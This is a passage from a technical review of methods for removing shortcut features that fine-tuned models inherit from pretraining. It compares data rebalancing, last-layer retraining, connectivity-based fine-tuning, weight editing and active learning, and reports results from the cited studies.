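The inherited bias was larger when the attribute was more strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute. This fits what Hermann and colleagues found about predictivity and availability. Larger fine-tuning sets reduced the inherited bias. For earrings, the gender model and the control had about the same bias after about 512 images. For bags under the eyes, which were harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender, this took about 4,096 images.

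These numbers mark the points at which Wang and Russakovsky's choice of pretrained model stopped mattering, not the amount of data needed to remove a shortcut. The fine-tuning data were themselves biased, so both models could still rely on gender to the same degree. More data could also widen the gap between the two models, as it did in an experiment on COCO with a very strong correlation between objects and gender, when the fine-tuning set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the data were so skewed that the model kept benefiting from the correlation.

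Changing the composition of the data worked better. In one experiment, only 20% of the faces with bags under the eyes belonged to women. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned MoCo, a model pretrained on unlabelled photographs, and raised this share in the fine-tuning data while keeping the total at 1,024 images. In one version they added different images, and in another they reweighted the existing ones. The gap in the table is the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men.

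| Women's share of faces with eye bags | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A modest change in the data removed most of the gap, even though the data were still somewhat biased at 40%. Adding new images helped more than reweighting, probably because it gave the model more examples of women with eye bags, while reweighting only made the same few count for more. The fall in AUC probably overstates how much the model got worse, because the test set kept the original 20% share, which still favored models that relied on gender. With only 128 fine-tuning images, larger changes in the data were necessary.

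The results on COCO were noisier. A model pretrained on photographs of places recognised chairs with an AUC of 0.84. When the share of chair images showing women rose from 20% to 40%, its AUC stayed the same and its gap shrank from −0.024 to −0.002. The gap was small to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than the result for eye bags.

### Whether frozen layers explain the disagreement

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the more pessimistic conclusion of Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. Wang and Russakovsky always trained every weight, while many of the earlier experiments retrained only the last layer. If frozen layers were the reason, full fine-tuning should remove the shortcuts that Salman and colleagues found, but the experimental results in the table do not support this.

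| Experiment | Fine-tuning data | Last layer only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Cue-free | Shortcut persisted | Persisted, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Balanced | Partly persisted | Removed |
| People with dogs | Cue-free | Persisted | Persisted |
| Gender and age | Women only | Persisted | Persisted |
| Gender and age | Balanced, men and women | Persisted | Persisted |
| Gender and 11 attributes (Wang and Russakovsky) | Biased, 1,024 images | Not tested | Inherited for 4 of 11 |

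Frozen layers account for one row, the yellow square with balanced data. In the two cue-free rows, the main problem is that nothing in the data contradicts the shortcut. The balanced row for gender and age contradicts the explanation, because the shortcut survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 images, more than twice the number at which the bias in eye bags converged.

The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and Russakovsky did find inherited bias for four attributes at 1,024 images. They never tested data without the cue, because every face in their data had a gender.

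Three other differences may matter for the CelebA results. Salman and colleagues pretrained their model on the same task they later fine-tuned it on, so pretraining had tied gender to the answer itself, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's model had learned to recognise gender but not to use it to predict hair colour or eye bags. The networks also differed, and ResNet-18, as noted earlier, was unusually sensitive to a planted cue. Finally, Wang and Russakovsky searched for the best step size and weight decay. The published results are not enough to separate these causes. An experiment could do so by keeping the pretrained model and the balanced data fixed and varying only the trainable layers and the length of training.

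Until then, the safest reading is that full fine-tuning on balanced data can sometimes remove a shortcut that fine-tuning on cue-free data leaves in place. A developer should still compare the fine-tuned model with a control model.

### Balancing by class and balancing by group

Balancing a dataset often means giving each answer the same number of examples. This is class balancing, and it doesn't make the cue uninformative. Group balancing equalises every combination of answer and cue, which does. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 films and balances them by discarding some:

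| | Healthy, no stamp | Healthy, stamp | Pneumonia, stamp | Pneumonia, no stamp | Share of stamped films with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 760 | 40 | 180 | 20 | 82% |
| Balanced by class | 190 | 10 | 180 | 20 | 95% |
| Balanced by group | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Class balancing discarded 30 of the 40 stamped films of healthy patients, so a stamp is now a stronger sign of pneumonia. Group balancing removes the correlation between stamps and pneumonia, but it leaves only 80 films and requires someone to record which ones have a stamp.

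LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found this effect in real datasets, though the shortcuts they studied came from biased fine-tuning data, not from pretraining. They fine-tuned all the weights of pretrained image and language models and compared several ways of balancing the classes. On Waterbirds, which has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, discarding landbirds to balance the classes lowered worst-group accuracy. Discarding them also shrank the already small group of landbirds on water.

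On CelebA, where the model predicts hair colour and gender is the shortcut cue, discarding images from the larger class raised worst-group accuracy. The only small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so all of its images stayed in the dataset and made up a larger share of it. Whether cutting the larger class helps therefore depends on which class contains the rare counterexamples.

The alternative is to keep all the data and either show the model the smaller class more often or multiply the loss on its examples. On CelebA and CivilComments, the datasets with the largest class imbalances, both methods helped at first, but as training went on, worst-group accuracy collapsed until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfitted the rare group in the smaller class because they saw the same few examples repeatedly. The researchers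 trained the models to completion, which on CelebA meant about three times as many steps as usual. Stopping early at a well-chosen point appeared to reduce the problem.

The linear calculation does not account for this danger, because it treats repeating the examples that contain the cue as equivalent to raising *p*. A large network can instead memorise the repeated examples and get them right while still using the shortcut on new ones. This is another reason new counterexamples are more useful than extra weight on old ones, though they are also harder to obtain.

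LaBonte and colleagues got better results on two datasets by combining the methods. They discarded part of the larger class and then showed the model both classes equally often. Worst-group accuracy was 81.1% on Waterbirds with the imbalance cut to 2:1, and 77.6% on CivilComments with it cut to 3:1. On CelebA, discarding images until the classes were equal was still best, at 74.1%. They could choose the right method for each dataset without knowing the groups, by picking the one with the highest worst-class accuracy on held-out data. So a developer who hasn't identified the cue can still avoid the worst choices. But class balancing doesn't repair a pretrained shortcut, because it weakens the link between cue and answer only by chance.

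### Features that the answer depends on

Group balancing has a limit that matters most in language. The calculation above assumed that the cue is unrelated to the right answer, so its best weight is 0. This holds for the irrelevant features described earlier but not for the necessary ones. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the two kinds using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right answer would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different answer would produce the answer in question. A stamp scores zero on both. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity for a contradiction between two sentences, because removing it usually changes the answer, but a low probability of sufficiency.

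One of their synthetic tasks shows why balancing can't treat the two alike. Each input is a sequence of ten symbols. The answer is 1 if either the first two symbols are the same or the symbol 2 appears somewhere, but not both. If each of these happens half the time, independently of the other, the presence of a 2 carries no information about the answer by itself. The data are therefore balanced, yet a model that ignores the 2 can only guess. Balancing the labels doesn't teach the model how the feature combines with others, which it has to learn to solve the task.

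Joshi and colleagues ran a similar test on real sentence pairs, in which RoBERTa-large had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second. They built one training set from pairs in which more than 80% of the words in the second sentence also appeared in the first, and another from pairs with less than 20% overlap. Each set had equal numbers of each answer. A model trained on the high-overlap pairs did badly on the low-overlap ones, especially when the first sentence implied the second. When the researchers grouped the pairs by an irrelevant punctuation mark instead, accuracy was much the same in both groups.

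Joshi and colleagues argue that the two kinds of pair require different knowledge. The answer may depend on knowing that "whole" and "entire" mean the same when overlap is high, and on knowing that northern Canada is cold when overlap is low. Balancing can't supply this knowledge if the examples don't contain it, so they conclude that a developer needs more examples of the rare combinations, or a larger model. Their test was harsher than ordinary group balancing because the model trained on only one group. It shows that equal label counts don't guarantee equal accuracy, but it doesn't measure how large the gap would be after training on both groups.

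### Mixing images and rewriting questions

A developer with too few counterexamples can try to make more by mixing existing images. *PatchMix Augmentation to Identify Causal Features in Few-shot Learning* (2022) replaces patches of a training image with patches from other images, so that backgrounds and other irrelevant features are no longer associated with a particular label. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, describes a related method called LISA. It builds on mixup, which blends two inputs into one, and selects which examples to combine.

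For the clinic, the simplest version would be to swap the corners of films. Replacing the corner of a randomly chosen half of its films with the corner of another film picked at random would halve the correlation between stamp and diagnosis, and replacing every corner this way would remove it. But the clinic has to know that the corner contains no part of a lung, or it will scramble the core feature as well. It also needs some stamped films to start with. Mixing can balance biased data, but it doesn't help with cue-free data because it can't introduce a cue that none of the images contains.

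In text, a developer can replace the cue by something random. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, applied this idea to reasoning questions. The cue there is how plausible the events sound. A model that has read that smoking causes cancer may answer a question about the two from memory and ignore the premises it was given. Causality-aware post-training, or CAPT, works in three steps:

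1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, finds the events in each question and replaces them with placeholders.
2. A program assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder.
3. The developer fine-tunes the target model on the rewritten questions, with the answers and, optionally, the reasoning.

New questions are rewritten in the same way before they are given to the fine-tuned model. Gui and Ji tested the method on PrOntoQA, a set of logical deductions, and CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect. Both require a choice between two answers, so guessing scores about 50%. Each has a commonsense version and an "anti-sense" version, in which events are swapped so that the statements clash with what was probably in a model's training data. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 83.5% on the commonsense version of PrOntoQA and 61.25% on the anti-sense version. On CLadder, it scored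 56.4% and 59.1%, so there was no sign of the shortcut there.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on commonsense questions only. The table gives accuracy when it also learned to write out its reasoning.

| Test and training set | Ordinary, commonsense | Ordinary, anti-sense | CAPT, commonsense | CAPT, anti-sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 100 questions | 99.5% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
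| PrOntoQA, 200 questions | 100% | 75.0% | 95.0% | 88.5% |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data | 100% | 74.0% | 99.5% | 93.0% |
| CLadder, 100 questions | 68.0% | 68.9% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| CLadder, 200 questions | 68.7% | 68.9% | 79.0% | 79.9% |
| CLadder, 90% of the data | 95.4% | 95.7% | 93.1% | 94.6% |

In ordinary fine-tuning on PrOntoQA, the cue kept predicting the answer. The model soon answered nearly every commonsense question correctly, but more data of the same kind barely improved its accuracy on anti-sense questions. When it learned only the final answers, anti-sense accuracy was 61.5% after training on 100 questions and 58.0% after training on 90% of the data. CAPT raised anti-sense accuracy at every training-set size. On CLadder, where the shortcut was weak or absent, CAPT helped when data were scarce but was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when data were plentiful.

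Gui and Ji report that accuracy on commonsense questions fell by no more than 3%. On PrOntoQA, this holds only for the largest training set. After training on 100 questions, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from losing the shortcut, which had helped the model on commonsense questions, and some from mistakes in the rewriting.

Assigning the letters randomly also matters. When Gui and Ji assigned them in alphabetical order, the model learned faster at first but ended up significantly less accurate. This is probably because the order of the letters partly indicated each event's role in the question, so the rewriting introduced a new cue.

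It's less clear that CAPT repairs the model itself. Test questions are rewritten too, so they never contain the events that would trigger the shortcut, and part of the benefit may come from the rewriting alone. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 78.0% on a version of PrOntoQA with made-up words for the events, compared with 61.25% on the anti-sense version. The fine-tuned weights may still contain the old association between events and answers. Checking this would require testing the model on the original questions without rewriting them.

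## Choosing which weights to retrain

A developer who has balanced data must then choose which weights to train on them. Retraining only the last layer is quick and needs few examples, but the new layer can only use what the frozen layers already compute. Full fine-tuning can change those computations, though it often changes them little. A third option is to train the model's internal activations directly, for instance by making them more like those of a better model.

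### Last-layer retraining

In a typical classifier, all the layers but the last turn an input into a list of numbers *z*, its features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed repairing only this layer, in four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the available data, even if they are biased.
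2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Run a small group-balanced dataset through the frozen layers once and store the features.
4. Train a new last layer on the stored features by logistic regression.

If the answers *y*ᵢ are +1 or −1, the last step looks for the weights *w* that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ *w* · *z*ᵢ)) + λ‖*w*‖₁.

The sum is small when the scores *w* · *z*ᵢ are large and have the right sign. The other term, the penalty, adds up the sizes of the weights and pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. This matters because the balanced dataset often has fewer examples than there are features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, while the clinic in the earlier example had 80 films left after balancing by group. The strength of the penalty, λ, is the only setting to tune.

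The method assumes that the frozen layers already encode the core feature and that the last layer gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by taking a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuning it on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. It had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but its predictions often followed the background when the two conflicted.

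The assumption can fail. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture, the core feature, in the bottom half. When the digit always agreed with the answer in training, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still identify the bottom picture reliably if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the digit agreed with the answer in only 99% of the training images, retraining the last layer worked for cars and trucks too. Even a few counterexamples in the original training data can therefore make a later repair much easier.

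Kirichenko and colleagues compared their method with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the whole network and keeps increasing the weight on whichever group has the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
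|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Last-layer retraining did about as well as group DRO on three of the four benchmarks. It also needs much less labelling, because group DRO requires a group label for every training example. But last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy on data with the original mix of groups, where the shortcut had helped. The average fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 82.8% to 82.1% on MultiNLI.

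These four shortcuts came mostly from the data used in the first step, not from pretraining. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a pretrained shortcut. ImageNet models tend to classify objects by texture, so they may mistake a cat with an elephant's skin for an elephant. On images where shape and texture conflict, a ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual texture raised this to 34.0%, while training a new network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer therefore corrected only part of the shortcut, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

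### What training for the worst group changes

Also in 2022, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues asked in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* whether group DRO produces better features or only a better last layer. They trained networks with several methods, including ordinary training and group DRO, and then retrained every network's last layer in the same way. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After last-layer retraining, it was 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Across six image and text datasets, no method designed to improve worst-group accuracy beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after this retraining. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO models, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

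The same experiments may explain the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw when they trained too long on reweighted data. Izmailov and colleagues also saw worst-group accuracy fall late in training, but after last-layer retraining, these networks did about as well as networks whose training was stopped early. Most of the late damage therefore seems to be in the last layer, where fixing it takes little compute.

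The starting weights mattered more than the training method. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer reached a worst-group accuracy of 56% when it started from random weights and 94% when it started from ImageNet weights. This dependence on pretraining also makes Waterbirds a poor test of repair methods. Izmailov and colleagues took an ImageNet model that had never trained on Waterbirds, gave it a new last layer, and got 88.2%. With a stronger model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, they got 94% this way and 94.3% after training the model on Waterbirds. The model had little left to learn because many of the bird species are classes in that larger dataset.

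### When the last layer can't separate the features

A small example shows when last-layer retraining must fail. Let *c* be +1 or −1 depending on the lungs, and *s* be +1 or −1 depending on the stamp. Suppose the frozen layers compute only *z*₁ = *c* + *s*. When the stamp and the lungs agree, *z*₁ is +2 or −2. When they disagree, *z*₁ is 0, and no weight on it can recover *c*. But if the frozen layers also compute *z*₂ = *c* − *s*, the last layer can add the two and get 2*c*, which doesn't depend on the stamp. A feature that mixes the core feature with the cue is therefore harmless if another feature can cancel the cue.

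Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such mixtures in a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did. Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing combination, then retrained the last layer on 240 balanced images.

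| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, a different group was worst, at 77.7%. It's also doubtful that the patch caused most of the original errors, since pasting one onto a malignant lesion made no real difference to accuracy before retraining. A simpler explanation is that only about 12% of the training images were malignant, so the model leaned towards "benign".

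Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of an image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion, and some mainly to the patch or other irrelevant areas. Others responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one. The new last layer still used some of these switching features. This doesn't prove that the patch still affected the answers, since other features might have cancelled its effect, but the new layer gave zero weight to 96% of the features, so few were left that could cancel it. Le and colleagues also point out that the maps may be inaccurate.

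If the damage were always in one known layer, a developer could retrain only that layer. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether it is, using four architectures and three image datasets. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on biased data and the rest on balanced data. Their method splits the harm done by biased data into two parts. To use invented numbers, a network might have an error rate of 8% after training on balanced data and 40% after training on biased data. If retraining the biased network's last layer on balanced data lowers its error rate to 14%, that layer's weights account for 26 of the 32 extra percentage points. The other 6 points come from core features that the earlier layers failed to keep, which retraining the last layer can't recover.

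Tsoy and Konstantinov found that no single block accounted for all of the harm in any of their settings. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers mostly by losing the core feature. The pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that they advise against a general rule about which layers to retrain. They trained the blocks side by side from the start, so their results show how a shortcut forms more directly than how to undo one.

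If later layers lose the core feature, earlier ones may still have it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024) therefore trained the new classifier on features selected from every layer. They report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. The method keeps most of the simplicity of last-layer retraining because all the original weights stay frozen.

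### Fine-tuning that leaves the mechanism unchanged

Training every weight allows the network to learn better features, but it may not learn them. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) compares how a model responds to changes in the input before and after fine-tuning. A model is invariant to a change if making that change at random doesn't increase its loss, and two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same changes. If moving the stamp increases an X-ray model's errors both before and after fine-tuning, the two versions can be mechanistically similar even if the newer one is more accurate. The definition is coarse, because a model that relies on the stamp half as much as before still isn't invariant to moving it.

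Lubana and colleagues connect this to the shape of the loss. Write θ₁ for all the weights of one model and θ₂ for those of another with the same architecture. The points on the straight line between them are

θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*)θ₁ + *t*θ₂, with *t* from 0 to 1.

Each point is a complete set of weights, so a researcher can load it into the network and measure its loss. The two models are linearly connected if the loss at every point is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Otherwise there is a barrier between them.

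The smallest example of a barrier is a network with two weights that computes *w*₁*w*₂*x* and should output *x*. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both do this, but halfway between them the weights are (0, 0) and the output is always 0. The networks with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, so a barrier alone doesn't show that two models work differently. Researchers first have to rule out rearrangements of the weights that leave the function unchanged. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains after that, the two models must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this for a simplified network and support it with experiments on larger ones.

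In those experiments, they pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 images with a small added box whose position depended on the image's class, then fine-tuned all the weights on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate (the size of each training step), the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the pretrained one and still used the box to predict the class. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one no longer used the box.

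A large learning rate could not have helped the linear model described earlier, because its weight on an absent cue never changes. In a deep network, large steps probably change weights that help detect both the cue and other things. They also damage useful features. Lubana and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned this way may need about as much data as one trained from scratch, which would defeat the purpose of pretraining.

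The one exception was when every pretraining image had a box. In that case, even a small learning rate produced a network that ignored the box, because the pretrained network had learned nothing about the images themselves and had to build new features to do the new task.

### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If a barrier goes with a change of mechanism, a developer could try to force the model across one. Lubana and colleagues do this with connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which minimises a sum of three losses:

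- The ordinary classification loss on a small dataset without the cue.
- A barrier loss. At each step, the method picks a random point on the line between the current weights and the pretrained ones, and pushes the loss at that point, measured on images with the cue, towards 1.
- An invariance loss. For each class, it penalises the squared distance between the average features of images with the cue and the average features of images without it.

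The barrier loss moves the model away from its old mechanism, but by itself it doesn't determine what the new one will be. The invariance loss steers the model towards a mechanism that ignores the cue. When Lubana and colleagues removed either loss, the method worked less well.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 images, 60% of which had a box, then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes. In the last column, each image shows one class but has a box in the position for another, and the figure is how often the model predicted the box's class. A model that didn't use the box would score about the same in the first three columns and about 10% in the last.

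| Method | No box | Box in its usual place | Box in a random place | Followed the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| All weights, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer, then all weights | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

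Ordinary fine-tuning would have ranked first in a test on images without boxes, though it had hardly reduced the shortcut. CBFT almost eliminated the shortcut but lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points. It removed less of the shortcut on CIFAR-100, where both the colour and the position of the box depended on the class. After CBFT, the model's predictions there still followed the box 14.6% of the time when 60% of the pretraining images had one, and 46.0% of the time when 90% did.

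These results contradict Kirichenko and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned on images without the cue, while Kirichenko and colleagues retrain the last layer on balanced data, which here would have meant images with boxes in random places. The comparison also favours CBFT, because its barrier and invariance losses use images with the cue, while the other methods in the table use only images without it. A developer who has labelled images with the cue could move the boxes to random places and fine-tune on the result. Full fine-tuning on balanced data removed the model's reliance on the yellow square in Salman and colleagues' experiment. CBFT is therefore most attractive when the cue is hard to move or remove in individual images.

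### When pretraining did not build the representation

All of these methods work best if the pretrained network already represents what the task needs. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning can supply a representation that pretraining left out. Its experiments measure generalization on a synthetic task in which no spurious feature competes with a core one, so they are relevant to repairing shortcuts but don't test it directly.

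Yang and Park pretrained small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw each city only as a code, without its coordinates, so they had to infer the cities' locations from the statements. The models were then fine-tuned on a new task, finding the angle between the line joining two cities and the line joining two others. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed the two regions, which requires a single map that includes both.

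Yang and Park pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. They treated any accuracy up to 0.205, a range they call the null band, as a failure to generalize, and 216 of the 278 models fell in it. Most models answered questions within a single region well (median accuracy 0.89), so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

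Choosing the model with the lowest pretraining loss would have been a poor strategy, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest losses were among the 15 best after fine-tuning. Repeating the fine-tuning wouldn't have helped much either. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned ten times, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in the results.

To check that the map made the difference, Yang and Park gave some models the true coordinates of every city during both stages of training. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Accuracy stayed at 0.17 when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities.

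Yang and Park also pretrained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. These models learned two separate maps. Yang and Park then trained them on the missing relations, using all seven pretraining tasks, and tested them on the new task. The results of all 25 runs fell within the null band.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 25 runs came from only five pretrained models. About 77.7% of the models with ordinary pretraining also failed, so five such models would all fail about 28% of the time (0.777⁵ ≈ 0.28). The maps are better evidence, because after the extra training they overlapped more but did not merge into one.

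Copying the representation of a better model did help. Yang and Park continued pretraining a poor model while penalising

‖*h*₅(*x*; θ) − *h*₅(*x*; θ_teacher)‖²,

the squared distance between its activity after the fifth layer and that of a good model, the teacher, on the same text. They kept the penalty on during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27 in two poor models, and from 0.08 to 0.32 in a model with two separate maps. Training the poor models to imitate the teacher's outputs instead left them at 0.07, even though their outputs became more similar to the teacher's. For repair, this means that matching a better model's answers may not be enough to acquire the features behind them.

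The improved models still scored far below the 0.90 possible with the true coordinates. Yang and Park repeated part of the experiment with Pythia language models, which had to combine two facts, such as a person's city and that city's country. In a model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on new combinations was 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.403 with the teacher's representation. A control that kept the model close to its own original activity reached 0.256. Copying the teacher's representation worked only from deep layers, and it is unknown whether it would work in much larger models. Anyone using this method to repair a shortcut would also have to check the teacher for the same shortcut, because the copied activity may encode it.

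### Editing weights without further training

Two methods from 2026 change a language model's weights directly. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, worked with models that write out long chains of reasoning. Adding an irrelevant condition to a maths problem often makes such a model fail, presumably because almost every condition in a normal problem matters. Their method has four steps:

1. Find up to 20 problems that the model solves in the original version but not after someone adds an irrelevant condition.
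2. Measure how the condition changes the model's internal activity, and average this over the problems to get a direction *d*. The researchers compute one direction from the words where the model's predictions change most and another from whole responses.
3. Find the components that contribute most to each direction. These are individual neurons for the first direction and attention heads, which move information between words, for the other.
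4. Replace each selected component's output weights *W* with (*I* − *dd*ᵀ)*W*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *d* has length 1.

The last step removes the part of a component's output that lies along *d* and leaves the rest unchanged. If a component adds (3, 4) to the model's activity and *d* is (1, 0), it adds (0, 4) after the edit.

Across five models and five sets of maths problems, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points on problems with an irrelevant condition and by 2 points on the originals. The relative gap between the two fell from 17.6% to 2.5%. But in a model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the original version of one problem set fell from 73.5% to 71.3%. The test problems had the same kind of irrelevant condition as the 20 used to find the directions, so the results show a repair on known counterexamples but not whether the edit helps with other distractions. They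 also don't show whether the fault came from pretraining.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit only what fine-tuning has added. For each weight matrix, they subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it and split the difference into a sum of simple parts:

Δ*W* = Σᵢ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ.

Sun and Troitskii use the singular value decomposition to split the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix into parts. Each part responds to one input direction, *v*ᵢ, and writes to one output direction, *u*ᵢ, with strength σᵢ. They add only the strongest parts back to the original weights. They suspect that fine-tuning stores the task's broad patterns in the strong parts and less consistent patterns, including shortcuts, in the weak ones.

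The experiments covered three language models with up to 7 billion parameters and four text-classification datasets. Keeping 5% to 20% of the update's parts reduced the accuracy gap between groups by 23% to 68% and lowered overall accuracy by less than 2 points. Discarding the strongest parts instead made accuracy fall faster than the gap. Limiting the update to a few parts from the start of training, as the common method LoRA does, didn't reduce the gap in the same way.

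Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free, but they chose how much of the fine-tuning update to keep by measuring the gap on group-balanced data, which requires group labels. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may also come from partly undoing the fine-tuning. In a test where a planted marker gave away every answer, discarding more of the update raised accuracy from about 51% to 87%, only because the model was returning to its original state. The method can't repair a shortcut that was already in the pretrained model, because it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged.

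### A rule for choosing

If the attribution test shows that fine-tuning added the shortcut, a developer can start by truncating the update or repeating the fine-tuning on better data. For a shortcut from pretraining, the evidence supports trying the cheapest training first and moving on only when a test shows that it isn't enough:

1. Retrain the last layer on part of the balanced data and test it on the rest. Keep this version if every group does well enough and adding or removing the cue rarely changes a prediction.
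2. If it falls short, train a classifier on features from all the layers. If this works, the core feature was present but the later layers had lost it.
3. If that also fails, fine-tune all the weights on balanced data that include the cue. Try several learning rates and choose between them by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, since a low rate may leave the old mechanism in place and a high one may destroy useful features.
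4. If the model then fits the training data but still fails on new combinations of familiar things, look for a different pretrained model, or copy the representation of one that succeeds.

The clinic can run the first two steps in minutes once it has stored the features of its films. Failure at these steps doesn't prove that the model lacks the core feature, because 80 films may be too few to find it among thousands of features. The clinic should therefore repeat the first step with 20, 40 and 80 films. If accuracy in the worst group is still rising at 80, collecting more counterexamples is a better use of effort than training more layers.

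## Collecting counterexamples from annotators and what they cost

A clinic with only 80 balanced films will often need more counterexamples than it has. People can supply them in several ways. In active learning, people label examples chosen according to the model's uncertainty. In counterfactual editing, they change an existing example just enough to change the correct answer. In adversarial collection, they write new examples that the current model gets wrong. Most of the experiments described here date from 2019 to 2023 and used much weaker models than those of 2026, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons each procedure works or fails should stay relevant for longer.

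### Active learning

Labelling films at random wastes effort when counterexamples are rare. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether a pretrained model can help to find them. The training images of stars and moons that Geirhos and colleagues used couldn't show whether shape or location mattered, but a label for one star in a moon's corner would have settled it. Active learning looks for examples like that star, in four steps:

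1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on a small labelled set.
2. Run it on a pool of unlabelled examples and give each one the score *a*(*x*) = −maxᵢ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*), where *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to answer *y*ᵢ.
3. Ask people to label the examples with the highest scores, which are the ones where the model is least confident.
4. Add these to the labelled set, fine-tune the original model again, and repeat.

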